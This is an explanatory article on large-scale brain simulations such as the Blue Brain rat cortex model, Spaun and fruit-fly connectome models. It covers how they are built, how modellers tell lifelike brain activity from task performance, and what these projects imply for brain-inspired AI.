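# Large-scale brain simulations and what they show about brain-inspired AI

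## What is a brain simulation, and what could it show about AI?

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates how a network of nerve cells, modelled on those of a real animal, would behave from one moment to the next. Neuroscientists had been writing small ones for decades before the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne set out in 2005 to rebuild a patch of rat cortex cell by cell. The European Union's much larger Human Brain Project followed in 2013. A group at the University of Waterloo in Canada built Spaun, a model that takes images of digits as input and writes its answers with a simulated arm. More recently, several teams have run models based on the mapped wiring of a fruit fly's entire brain.

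According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), many scientists want a working brain model for studying perception and memory, and clinicians want one for trying out treatments. Others hope for AI whose design resembles the human brain closely enough to make its behaviour easier to align with human values. That hope depends on the idea that a machine could gain abilities because its builders copied parts of a brain, even if they could not fully explain why those parts work.

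The success of ordinary AI does not settle whether this is true, because the artificial neural networks behind chatbots took their name and a few principles from the brain but have a different architecture. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares these networks to airplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame instead of feathers and flapping wings. A brain simulation is modeled much more closely on the brain.

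### Neurons, synapses and wiring maps

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends them out through a fiber called the axon. It keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter. Depending on the synapse, the chemical makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, a fruit fly's brain about 140,000, a mouse's about 70 million and a human's about 86 billion.

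Synapses also grow stronger or weaker with use, a process called plasticity that learning depends on. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine, change how neurons and synapses respond without changing the wiring, so the same circuit can produce different behaviour in a hungry animal and a fed one. Some neurons are also connected by gap junctions, which pass electrical current directly between them without a neurotransmitter.

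A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. To make one, researchers chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. As of September 2025, complete maps existed only for small animals, including the worm and the adult fruit fly, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The largest dense map from a mouse covered one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

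These maps leave out much of what a modeller needs. Electron microscopy reveals little about which neurotransmitter a neuron releases, which receptors sit at a synapse or which ion channels (the pores that let charge through the membrane) a cell has. Most connectomes also do not record gap junctions. A map may show that two neurons touch at forty places, but it does not directly measure how strongly one drives the other.

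### How much detail to model

The coarsest brain models treat a whole region as one unit with an average level of activity, and link the regions according to the nerve tracts between them. Such a model can reproduce slow rhythms and patterns seen in brain scans. It contains no individual neurons, so it cannot represent a specific circuit, such as the one an animal uses to tell sugar from salt. A rate model is more detailed and gives each neuron, or small group of neurons, a number for how often it fires. It can represent such a circuit, but not the timing of individual spikes. The units in most artificial neural networks are about as simple as those in a rate model.

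Most of the large simulations use spiking neurons, and the commonest kind is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It has no shape, only a voltage V, which obeys one equation:

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R · I

Here I is the total input current from other neurons, and R is the membrane's resistance, which sets how far that current moves the voltage. The leak term, −(V − V_rest), returns V to its resting value when there is no input, at a speed set by the time constant τ. When V reaches a threshold, the program registers a spike, resets V and delivers a small positive or negative push to every downstream neuron. The size of each push represents the strength of that synapse. The equation ignores where on the cell an input lands and which ion channels the cell has. Its basic form also omits plasticity and neuromodulation, though a modeller can add rules for both.

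A compartmental model represents a neuron's branching shape by dividing the branches into many short pieces, each with its own voltage and ion channels, and letting current flow between neighbouring pieces. Two inputs on the same small branch can then interact before either affects the rest of the cell. The model still omits the cell's internal chemistry, its genes and the non-neuronal cells around it unless the modeller adds them.

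A more detailed model has more parameters to set. Schons estimates that a single digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of parameters or more, and that detailed versions often have millions. The best source for those values is recordings of living neurons, which are scarce. When Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field, no one had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. A detailed model can therefore involve more guesswork than a simple one.

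A brain simulation can be detailed in some respects but not others. Zanichelli and colleagues score models separately on several measures, including the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, plasticity, neuromodulation and resolution in time. A model with highly detailed compartmental neurons may have estimated wiring and no ability to learn, while one with exact wiring may use identical neurons throughout. None of the models they rated scored highly on every measure.

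After a 2007 workshop in Oxford, the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). It lists eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be modelled, from modules of "classic AI" at the coarsest to quantum interactions at the finest. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought the necessary level was somewhere between spiking networks and compartmental models that also track chemical concentrations. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two others suspected that early emulations would need to include the states or locations of protein complexes.

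All of them depended on what the roadmap calls scale separation, meaning that small-scale events affect large-scale ones only through a few summary quantities. This is why physicists can predict the growth and decay of a laser's light without following every atom, which is not possible for turbulent fluids. If brains are like lasers in this respect, modellers can safely leave out detail below some level, but if they are like turbulent fluids, every simplified model will go wrong in ways that matter. The roadmap treats this as an open empirical question, and the answer affects any attempt to copy the brain only in part.

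### Simulation and emulation

The difference between a simulation and an emulation matters here, though many writers use the terms interchangeably. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, whether or not it reproduces the internal causes. They call it an emulation if it matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a stated level of detail.

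Sandberg and Bostrom give the distinction a mathematical form. Let a brain have a state x, which changes by a rule f under inputs I, and let a function g turn the state into outputs:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state X, rule F and output function G simulates the brain if its outputs match the brain's outputs O within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same as the brain's rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This excludes models in which a well-chosen G produces the right outputs from the wrong internal process. Applied strictly, the definition is too demanding, because even three neurons can behave chaotically and drift away from any copy. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

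The 2025 report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably invent something plausible, because a diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

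By this standard, every project so far has produced simulations, in the broad sense of models that reproduce some properties of a brain. That isn't necessarily a defect for AI. Coefficient Giving, a research funder, has published a report on how much computing power would match the brain's, and one of its methods requires only enough detail "to replicate task-performance". An engineer who wants a capable machine can accept that level of detail, because the machine doesn't need a particular person's memories.

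### The hybrid path and its assumption

The hybrid path copies some of the brain's structure or principles and engineers the rest, without copying a whole individual brain. Bostrom, who calls this neuromorphic AI, described it in *Superintelligence* (2014) and, the same year, in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. The article lists it separately from whole brain emulation, which would copy a particular brain in full. Neuromorphic AI would use elements from biology without full biological realism. Some of those elements are already familiar: the brain is a neural network, it learns by reinforcement, and it processes perception in a hierarchy. Bostrom suggests that a few more such principles might be enough for programmers to assemble the rest. Eth (2017) similarly describes three routes, placing AI "based loosely on the principles of the human brain"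 between AI built from the ground up and full emulation.

The central assumption of brain-inspired AI is that copying the brain's structure can produce abilities that the builders do not fully understand. Bostrom accepts this assumption but worries about it, because neuromorphic AI could succeed with "a less than full understanding", whereas a mathematical approach would tend to force programmers to know what they were doing. He also expects work on brain emulation to contribute to neuromorphic AI before it produces even a crude emulation. *Superintelligence 27*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, reports that he considers this link "probably bad".

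The case for the assumption comes largely from the 2008 roadmap, in which Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulating a brain requires a database of its parts and the local rules by which those parts change one another's states. A team could finish the copy without knowing why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. But Sandberg and Bostrom add that the team would still need some functional understanding to recognise which data matter and to test the result.

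That qualification matters more for the hybrid path than for emulation. A complete copy includes whatever makes the brain work, even if no one has identified it, but a partial copy includes it only if the builders chose the right part, which takes some understanding of the brain. The argument for full emulation therefore does not automatically apply to the hybrid path, but it does if the useful structure is compact and easy to separate from the rest of the brain. The roadmap's example of a spin-off for AI relies on such a structure. It would simulate cortical microcircuitry and its learning rules efficiently enough to serve as a general learning system. Experiments could show whether the cortex contains a part that can be separated in this way.

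A few dozen neurons in the lobster generate the rhythms of its stomach. The roadmap lists this circuit among the few neural systems for which models come close to the complexity of the real thing. Yet *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* reports that decades of mapping, recording and modelling have not fully revealed how the circuit's limited functions emerge. Researchers can therefore build a detailed model well before they can explain how the circuit works, as the hybrid path requires. But anyone who wanted to extract only the essential part of the circuit would have trouble knowing what to take.

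### Four ways of building

The projects differ in where their structure comes from and in who or what supplies their abilities, so a success means something different in each case.

Bottom-up reconstruction begins with measured parts. The Blue Brain team assembled model neurons according to statistics from rat tissue, ran the model and observed what happened. If such a model began to solve problems, that would very strongly support the assumption, since nobody would have designed the ability in. Lifelike electrical activity would not be enough, because tissue can be active without doing anything a psychologist would call thinking. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the parts might be wrong, the patch of tissue might be too small, or the model might lack senses and a body.

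Top-down modelling works in the reverse order, starting with what the brain does. The designers of Spaun chose functions such as recognising a digit or holding a list in memory, then calculated the connections that would make spiking neurons perform them. If such a model works, it shows that neuron-like parts can carry out the designers' theory of the task. It gives little support to the assumption that copying a brain can work without understanding it, because the designers began with an understanding of the task. If the model fails, that is evidence against their theory but would barely affect the assumption about copying.

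An untrained connectome model takes its connections from a wiring map, and none of its parameters are fitted to the behaviour being tested. In the 2024 fly model that Schons describes, researchers at Berkeley fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons, let the activity spread, and compared the result with recordings from real flies. A correct prediction is direct evidence that wiring produces function, provided that the real wiring does better than a control network made by shuffling the connections while preserving chosen statistics, such as the number of connections per neuron. A wrong prediction might mean that wiring alone is not enough to predict the behaviour, or that the map lacks something specific, such as gap junctions or the true strengths of the synapses.

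Trained connectome models keep the mapped connections and let an optimisation program adjust other values, such as synaptic strengths, until the network performs a task or reproduces recordings. This is the closest to what an engineer on the hybrid path would do. It is also the easiest kind of success to misread, because training can make many networks perform well, including ones with no biological wiring. Researchers can test whether the wiring matters by giving a rewired network the same training. The real wiring has contributed something if it learns from fewer examples or correctly predicts the activity of neurons left out of the fitting, but if both networks do equally well, the training explains the performance.

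A simulated body complicates both kinds of connectome model because it needs an interface, which is the rules or trained networks that turn simulated senses into neural input and neural output into movement. A capable interface can make a simulated fly walk convincingly regardless of what its simulated brain is doing.

The table lists the main projects. The neuron counts for the two 2024 models come from Schons.

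| Project | Date | Neurons | Level of detail | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm models (*C. elegans*) | Wiring map 1986, models since | 302 | Varies, from simple units to compartments | Basic movement |
| Spaun | 2012 | 2.5 million | Integrate-and-fire | Eight, including digit recognition and list memory |
| Human Brain Project | 2013–2023 | No single model | From regional averages to compartments | Varies by model |
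| Blue Brain, rat cortex | 2015 | About 31,000 | Compartmental, wiring inferred from statistics | None |
| Fly whole-brain model, Berkeley | 2024 | About 140,000 | Integrate-and-fire, wiring from a connectome | Predicting neural responses in feeding and grooming |
| Human-scale model, Fudan University | 2024 | 86 billion | Integrate-and-fire, wiring estimated from an MRI scan | Feasibility test |

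## How can one tell cognition from lifelike brain activity?

A simulated patch of cortex can fire at realistic rates and rhythms without doing anything an animal needs a brain for. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* describes Traub and colleagues' model of a single column of cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals to it. The model had 3,560 compartmental neurons and produced gamma oscillations (fast rhythms common in alert animals), sleep spindles (brief trains of waves typical of light sleep) and bursts like those of an epileptic seizure. The researchers considered it an extremely preliminary step towards understanding learning or information processing. It had no plasticity and lacked many cell types. They had built it to study rhythms and seizures, not to perform a task.

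A real brain does little perceiving or deciding during deep sleep or a major seizure, so a simulation's match with brain recordings isn't enough to show useful computation. Simple models can also produce such matches. *Inhibitory control of correlated intrinsic variability in cortical networks* reports that a model with very few physiological properties reproduced a wide range of the dynamics seen in different species, brain areas and behavioural states. If so few properties are enough, finding the same dynamics in a much larger model is weak evidence that the larger model computes anything.

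The neuroscientist David Marr described the underlying problem in *Vision* (1982), where he argued that a full account of an information-processing device has three levels. The computational level states what the device computes and why. The algorithmic level describes how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. For example, a cash register computes sums, perhaps by adding digits from right to left and carrying, and either gears or transistors can implement that procedure.

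Firing rates and waves describe a brain at the implementation level. A processor stuck in an endless loop has the same clock rhythm as one adding up a shopping bill, so an engineer who recorded only the rhythm could not tell them apart.

The hybrid path relies on copied circuits working even if nobody can describe them at the upper two levels. Testing such a copy still requires knowing which outputs would be correct, which is part of a computational description. In *Why build a virtual brain?*, Colombo (2016) argues that most large simulations at best fit existing biophysical data. In Colombo's view, the main obstacle for brain-inspired computing is ignorance of the general principles that make biological intelligence robust and flexible, rather than a lack of biological realism.

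Chris Eliasmith, who led the Spaun project, makes a similar criticism in *How to build large, multi-scale, functional brain models* (2014). He objects that the large models built by the Human Brain Project and IBM's SyNAPSE project showed no interesting motor, perceptual or cognitive behaviour. Researchers therefore could not compare these models with much of what they know about brains, such as reaction times and error rates.

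Eliasmith says that the builders of a large model should tie it closely to behaviour and use methods that let them vary the amount of detail. They can then run the same task with simple neurons and with compartmental ones. If performance stays the same, the task didn't need the extra detail. A team that settles on one "correct" level of detail in advance and waits for behaviour to emerge doesn't learn whether the task needs that much detail.

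There are fair reasons to build detailed bottom-up models of the brain, but they don't justify crediting the models with cognition. A defender of this approach could argue that nobody knows what behaviour to expect from a small patch of cortex, because it never acts alone in an animal. Traub and colleagues thought that detailed models of extensive circuits were needed to understand brain function, and a model with the wrong rhythms might well get the function wrong too.

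### What counts as cognition

Researchers disagree about what cognition is, and Facchin argues in *Why can't we say what cognition is* that cognitive science cannot currently supply necessary and sufficient conditions for it. The broadest definitions include almost any adaptive control of action by the senses. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* quotes one from Bourgine and Stewart, who call a system cognitive if its sensory inputs trigger actions in a way that satisfies "a viability constraint", roughly a condition for staying alive. A bacterium that swims towards food would qualify. *Reframing cognition* (2021) defends a research programme called basal cognition, which studies how simple organisms find and use what they need, in the hope of explaining how later organisms do the same.

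*What is cognition?* (Bayne, Brainard and colleagues, 2019) collects eleven researchers' answers to that question. The psychologist Richard Byrne broadly counts all acquiring, storing, retrieving and processing of information as cognition. Lars Chittka, who studies bees, requires "offline" processing, meaning activity that goes beyond tracking current sensory input. Nicky Clayton, who studies crows and jays, contrasts rules of thumb and simple association with flexible problem solving that an animal can transfer to new contexts.

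The philosopher Tim Bayne sets the most demanding of the four standards, the use of concepts. A creature that can represent a lion as wanting to eat it must also be able to represent itself as wanting to eat the lion, and it must be able to think of lions when none is there.

A narrow definition of cognition may hide what simple and complex organisms have in common. But Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, warns that if any responsiveness counts, nothing separates cognition from life's other functions. *A property cluster theory of cognition* offers a way to avoid both problems. It starts from the tests that comparative psychologists already use on animals, and identifies cognition with the kind of process that produces the cluster of properties those tests look for. For brain models also, it is more informative to say which tests a model has passed than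 to argue about whether it counts as cognitive.

Whether a system has cognition is a separate question from whether it is conscious, meaning that it has experiences. Byrne's definition covers both conscious and unconscious information processing, and people do much of this processing without noticing it. A model could pass every test below, and we still would not know whether it has experiences.

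### A ladder from dynamics to flexible behaviour

Brain models can be ranked by what they do, on a ladder with five rungs.

| Rung | What the model does | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic dynamics | Produces firing rates, rhythms or waves like those of a brain | A match with recordings that the builders did not use for fitting |
| Reflex | Gives an appropriate fixed response to a stimulus | The right response, and none to a control stimulus |
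| Closed-loop behaviour | Corrects its movements as they change what it senses | Success above chance that disappears without the senses |
| Learning | Behaves differently later because of what happened earlier | A change that depends on the specific experience |
| Flexible multi-task performance | Reuses the same parts for different tasks and switches between them | Several tasks and new inputs, with no changes by the builders |

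The rung for closed-loop behaviour requires a real or simulated body. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) explains that animal behaviour depends on an inner loop, in which the nervous system and the body affect each other, and an outer loop, in which the body and its surroundings affect each other. A reflex test usually cuts the outer loop. For example, the experimenter applies sugar and records a response, which has no effect on the next stimulus.

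Learning needs its own control, because training can change behaviour in ways unrelated to the lesson. An animal that avoids an odour after punishment has learned about the odour only if punishment without the odour does not have the same effect. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran this control on a simulated fly, and their network passed only after they weakened one class of synapse.

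Coordination distinguishes the top rung. In *Building a Behaving Brain*, Eliasmith points out that people move from writing an e-mail to making a drink to chasing a cat by combining many of the same brain areas in different ways. A machine with a separate program for each task could look equally versatile from outside, but a model counts as flexible in this sense only if it shares its parts between tasks.

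Researchers who accept the ladder can still disagree about where on it cognition begins. Byrne's definition counts reflexes as cognition, and Bourgine and Stewart's counts those that help keep the animal alive. Clayton and Chittka would look for more than simple association. Chittka grants that there is no clear line, because circuits that support simple association can also solve the exclusive-or problem, in which either of two cues alone signals a reward but both together do not. Bayne's standard probably excludes everything below the top rung and some models on it.

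The order is also only a rough guide to difficulty. Experience can modify some very simple reflexes, and a program with no body can perform many tasks without steering anything.

Barron, Halina and Klein, whose scheme Nejad Kourki discusses, divide the evolution of cognition into five transitions: networks of neurons, centralised nervous systems, recurrence (feedback loops), lamination (layering) and reflection. These transitions describe how nervous systems are organised, so a modeller could copy the loops and layers faithfully and still have a model at the lowest level of cognition.

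### The tests and their limits

The first thing to test is whether the simulation performs a task better than a baseline, since a simulated animal that wanders at random will sometimes bump into food. Success above that baseline shows that the network, interface and body can together do the task, but not how much each contributed. *System-level brain modeling* lists behavioural validation alongside structural similarity (whether a model's connections resemble the brain's) and functional similarity (whether its circuits operate like the brain's). A model can score well on both kinds of similarity without being able to perform any task.

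In videos of simulated animals, the source of the movement also matters. Wang-Chen and Ramdya distinguish forward simulations, which generate behaviour, from reverse simulations, in which researchers replay a real animal's recorded movements to estimate hidden quantities such as muscle forces. The gait in a reverse simulation looks lifelike because it is copied from a living animal.

Testing a model on new inputs helps to rule out memorisation. Transfer to new tasks is harder, and helps to rule out a machine that suits only one problem. Spaun has passed a version of each test. *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, 2012) reports that one unmodified model performed eight tasks and recognised handwritten digits absent from its training data. But a shortcut can transfer too. Chittka notes that animals can solve some counting tasks by the way they scan the display, without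 any grasp of number, and testing them on new displays that allow the same scanning won't detect this. Successful transfer also can't be credited to brain-like structure in particular, because ordinary artificial networks generalise as well.

Errors can show how a system represents information. People asked to repeat a list remember the first and last items best, while a program that stores the list in a file makes no mistakes. If a model's errors fall where people's do, it may be storing the list in a similar way, and the errors are useful to an engineer only as evidence of this. But a modeller can also produce the same pattern by adjusting parameters until it appears. To guard against this, Eliasmith kept Spaun's parameters the same across tasks and set the decay of its memory from separate experiments. Matching the shape of the human error curve is still weaker evidence than matching its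 values, and *A whole-task brain model of associative recognition* faults Spaun's evaluation for relying on qualitative comparisons.

To test whether a part is necessary, researchers can delete it, which is called lesioning. In a good lesion experiment, they also delete a random part of the same size for comparison, and check that other abilities survive. Damage can also be gradual. Eliasmith's group removed neurons from hundreds of copies of a model that took a standard reasoning test, and the whole distribution of scores shifted downwards. The group offered this as an explanation of cognitive decline in old age. But a part can be necessary without performing any cognition itself, just as a microphone cable is necessary to amplify a singer's voice but doesn't produce the singing.

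Researchers can test whether a behaviour depends on the particular pattern of connections by shuffling the connections and checking whether the behaviour survives. What the result shows depends on what the shuffle preserves. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) used five levels of shuffling, from moving connections anywhere in the nervous system to keeping every connection and exchanging only the synapse counts. If a behaviour survives swaps between neurons of the same type but not broader swaps, it depends on which types of neuron connect, not which individual neurons do. Coarse shuffles can mislead because they may silence the network, in which case a failure shows only that the behaviour needs some activity.

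The number of shuffled networks also matters. If the real wiring makes no difference, the real network and five shuffled ones are six draws from the same distribution, so the real one has a 2 in 6 chance of ranking highest or lowest. Reducing that chance to 5 percent (2 in 40) would require 39 shuffled networks. Muñoz Arias, who used five at each level, treats a single such result as an indication and looks for agreement across several levels and two connectomes.

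The replay test shows whether a model is using its senses. Researchers record the motor commands from a successful run, then play them back to the body from a slightly different starting direction, ignoring the network's new output. If the body still reaches its target, the model didn't need feedback. If it gets lost, feedback mattered, but a simple rule in the interface may have handled it instead of the network. A thermostat would also fail the test, because switching times recorded yesterday wouldn't suit today's weather.

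### A toy example: who is steering?

The remaining test is to remove the interface or hold its input from the network fixed. Imagine a simulated creature with two antennae, which measure the strength of an odour on the left, L, and on the right, R. A simulated brain produces one number, v. The programmer has written a rule for the creature's rate of turning to the left, in degrees per second:

turn = 100 · v · (L − R)

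Food lies to the left, so L is 0.6 and R is 0.4, and the rule reduces to 20v. With an intact brain, v = 1.5 and the creature turns towards the food at 30 degrees per second. If the odour difference stayed the same, it would complete a quarter turn in three seconds. With a rewired brain, v = 0.1 and the same turn would take 45 seconds, by which time the creature has walked away. With a large lesion, v = 0 and the creature never turns.

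The creature finds food with the real wiring and fails with the rewired or lesioned brain. It also fails when the experimenter replays recorded commands, because these can't respond to the odour. One might naturally conclude from these results that the brain's wiring produces the navigation.

The experimenter then replaces v with the constant 1. All three creatures turn towards the food at 20 degrees per second and find it. The programmer's rule already contained the comparison of left and right that steers the creature, and the network supplied only a signal that amounted to "approach".

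That signal could still be useful. Suppose one odour marks food and another marks poison, and the intact brain gives a positive v for the first and a negative v for the second. Replacing v with a constant would then steer the creature into the poison half the time. In this case, the network would make the choice and the rule would carry it out.

In a fly simulation, Minnick and colleagues scaled a hand-written odour rule by one number from their network. They acknowledged that restoring this number by hand did not show that the connectome computes the turn. When Muñoz Arias rebuilt their loop and held the number constant, the intact, shuffled and lesioned networks navigated about equally well. Trained interfaces can make the network's contribution even harder to judge, as in an experiment where a worm's connectome drove the body of a fly.

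### Is a simulated thought like a simulated storm?

The philosopher John Searle raised a more general objection in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He argued that we have no more reason to expect a computer simulation of thinking to think than to expect a simulation of a rainstorm to make us wet. If Searle is right, passing every test would show only that a model imitates cognition well.

The usual reply is that some processes consist of handling information, and a simulation of one of these does the same job as the original. A program that simulates a clerk adding 17 and 25, including carrying the one, gets 42 and has added the numbers. Similarly, a simulated network that identifies handwritten digits could sort real mail. Storms and eating are different, because a simulated storm delivers no water and simulated eating provides no nourishment.

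Searle's deeper claim was that a program only manipulates symbols by their form and so never understands what they mean. The addition example doesn't refute that, nor does it show that a simulated brain would feel anything. Someone who thinks experience depends on the physical chemistry of neurons will say that a simulation can no more produce experience than it can produce real rain. A correct sum is enough to answer the narrower question of whether copying brain structure can give a machine useful abilities. But this reply doesn't apply to a model that only reproduces the brain's rhythms, because nobody has identified a calculation that such a model carries out.

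## What did the Blue Brain Project build, and did its circuits perform any task?

The neuroscientist Henry Markram led the Blue Brain Project at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, for almost two decades. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes the project's best-known product, a digital reconstruction of 0.29 cubic millimetres of rat cortex from the area that handles touch from the hind limb. The model has about 31,000 neurons, 8 million connections between pairs of neurons and 37 million synapses.

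None of the circuits described below, including the later, much larger ones, had a task to perform. The researchers stimulated them, recorded their activity and compared it with recordings from real tissue.

### How the team built the circuit

Nobody had mapped every synapse in a piece of cortex this large, so the team sampled the tissue's parts and used rules to infer the rest.

Researchers first recorded from and stained more than 14,000 neurons in brain slices from two-week-old rats, but only 2,052 stained well enough for experts to classify them by shape. The team traced 1,009 of those in three dimensions and settled on 55 shape types. Slicing had cut off many branches, so an algorithm regrew them. The team then made variants of each neuron by slightly changing the angles and lengths of its branches.

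The researchers injected steps of current into more than 3,900 cells to sort them by electrical behaviour. Some fired steadily, while others stuttered or began with a burst. The researchers identified 11 electrical types, and combining these with the neurons' shapes gave 207 kinds of neuron. Each model neuron was divided into compartments, with up to 13 kinds of ion channel along its branches. An optimisation program adjusted the density of each channel until the model fired like cells of its type. The team then tested the models with currents it had not used for fitting, and about 40 percent passed.

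The team first had to work out how many neurons to place. Published densities of 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimetre were too low to account for the number of synapses in the tissue, so the team made its own counts and found about 108,700. A program then scattered cell bodies through a six-sided column about 2 millimetres tall, with 87 percent excitatory and 13 percent inhibitory, and gave each one a shape that suited its depth. The team built 42 versions of the column, some from individual animals' measurements and some from averages, to see how much the results varied.

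With the branches in place, the program looked for every spot where an axon came close enough to another neuron to form a synapse. It found about 638 million and kept roughly one in seventeen, thinning them in three steps:

1. It removed contacts at random, which eliminated pairs of neurons joined at implausibly many places.
2. It removed pairs joined at too few places, because connected neurons in the cortex usually share several synapses.
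3. It deleted more connections at random until the proportion of connected pairs and the spacing of synapses along each axon matched measurements.

A companion paper, *An algorithm to predict the connectome of neural microcircuits* (2015), reports that this sequence reproduces real connectivity but simple random thinning does not.

The team also had to decide how each synapse behaves. Some synapses weaken when a neuron fires repeatedly and others briefly strengthen, so the researchers sorted the model's 1,941 types of connection into a handful of such patterns. Where measurements were missing, they applied general rules, such as that every connection between two pyramidal cells, the cortex's main excitatory neurons, weakens with repeated use. They assigned the most common pattern to any connection the rules did not cover. Published synapse strengths produced responses that were too small,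 so the team raised them until the responses matched recordings, about threefold for excitatory synapses and twofold for inhibitory ones.

Very little of this connectivity came from direct measurement, and no synapse in the model corresponds to a specific synapse in a real rat. The team had recordings to check the strength of only about 20 of the 1,941 connection types, or 1 percent. It held back ten of these as a test, and the model's responses for them had a correlation of 0.6 with the measured ones, so the rules predicted connection strength only partly.

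The researchers also checked the total number of synapses on the circuit's neurons. They predicted 184 million, very close to the 182 million they calculated from electron microscopy. They estimated that only 20 percent of these synapses come from inside the circuit, while the rest belong to axons arriving from elsewhere in the brain. The match is weak evidence that the model is wired correctly, because the total depends mainly on how much dendrite the model contains and how densely synapses cover it, and would be about the same if the wrong neurons were connected.

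The model has no gap junctions, neuromodulation or non-neuronal cells. It also has no lasting plasticity, so it could not learn.

### What the simulations showed

The team ran the circuit on IBM supercomputers, at first with no sensory input. A steady current into the neurons was enough to produce slow bursts of activity, which spread through the layers about once a second, as they do in slices of living cortex.

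Experimenters usually keep such slices in fluid with a calcium concentration of 2 millimolar, about twice the level in a living brain. Calcium makes synapses more likely to release neurotransmitter, and this effect is stronger in excitatory synapses than in inhibitory ones. When the researchers lowered the concentration from 2 to 1.3 millimolar in the simulation, the balance shifted towards inhibition by a factor of about 3.5. At lower levels still, the bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly, out of step with one another. The change was sharp and happened between 1.23 and 1.31 millimolar, depending on which animal's measurements the team had used.

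The researchers then placed real brain slices on a grid of electrodes, lowered the calcium and saw the same change. This is some of the best evidence for the model because the simulation came first and the experiment could have contradicted it.

The calcium level also changed how the circuit responded to signals from the thalamus. At 2 millimolar, activating only four incoming fibres set off an all-or-nothing wave that crossed the whole simulated tissue. At 1.25 millimolar, the response grew with the number of fibres and stayed local. Only this second kind of response can carry much information about a stimulus's location and strength.

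Markram and colleagues next compared the circuit with several experiments on living animals, without adjusting its parameters to fit them. They imitated the flick of a whisker by activating 60 thalamic fibres. Most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory neurons generally fired first, as in real rats. However, fewer neurons than expected reduced their firing. The model also reproduced the division between "choristers", neurons that fire in step with the neurons around them, and "soloists", which do not, though it had somewhat too many choristers.

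These matches surprised the team, because many of the recordings came from adult animals, other cortical areas or even other species. But the researchers ran all the comparisons close to the calcium transition, and some of the matches disappeared further from it. The circuit also did not reproduce the way the cortex alternates between active and silent periods during sleep.

### The closest thing to a task

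One experiment in the 2015 paper tested whether the circuit's neurons could distinguish two stimuli. The researchers activated ten thalamic fibres to the left or right of the circuit's centre at 20 pulses a second for one second, ten times on each side. They examined whether the spikes of individual pyramidal neurons differed between the two sides. Many neurons distinguished stimuli 150 micrometres apart, and a few distinguished stimuli only 50 micrometres apart. The timing of a neuron's first spike was more informative than the number of spikes, and neurons performed best near the calcium transition.

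But the researchers told the stimuli apart themselves, by running a statistical test on the spikes afterwards. Nothing in the circuit used the difference to make a choice, and the circuit had no way to give a right or wrong answer. This result therefore belongs on the lowest rung of the ladder in the previous section, realistic dynamics.

Neurons in some parts of the circuit distinguished the stimuli much better than neurons elsewhere. This unevenness shrank when the team surrounded the circuit with six more circuits, so some of it was an artefact of modelling an isolated piece of tissue.

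The researchers varied the network's size from 10 to 1,000 minicolumns, which are narrow vertical groups of neurons. Above about 300 minicolumns, roughly the size of the original circuit, the calcium level at which the transition occurred stopped changing. They took this as evidence that a network of about this size is the smallest unit the cortex needs to process information. But they had measured the transition and the correlations between firing rates, so the evidence supports a minimum size only for those dynamics.

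### Larger circuits and plasticity

After 2015 the project applied its method to other parts of the brain. According to its *Timeline and Achievements*, the project generated plausible wiring for an entire mouse neocortex in 2019, with 10 million neurons and 88 billion connections, and published a working model of part of the thalamus in 2023. *Community-based reconstruction and simulation of a full-scale model of the rat hippocampus* (2024) used the same wiring method for CA1, a region involved in memory. The largest simulated circuit covers eight areas of the rat's touch cortex, and *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* (2025) used part of it to study brain waves.

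| Model | Size | Input | Output the researchers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse thalamus | 14,000 neurons, 6 million synapses | Stimulation in simulated wakefulness and sleep | Network activity |
| Rat hippocampus, CA1 | 821 million synapses | Signals from connected regions | Responses and rhythms |
| Rat touch cortex | 4.2 million neurons, 14.2 billion synapses | Background noise, simulated touch, simulated light stimulation | Spikes and membrane voltages |
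| Part of the touch cortex | About 210,000 neurons | Simulated whisker flick | Simulated EEG |

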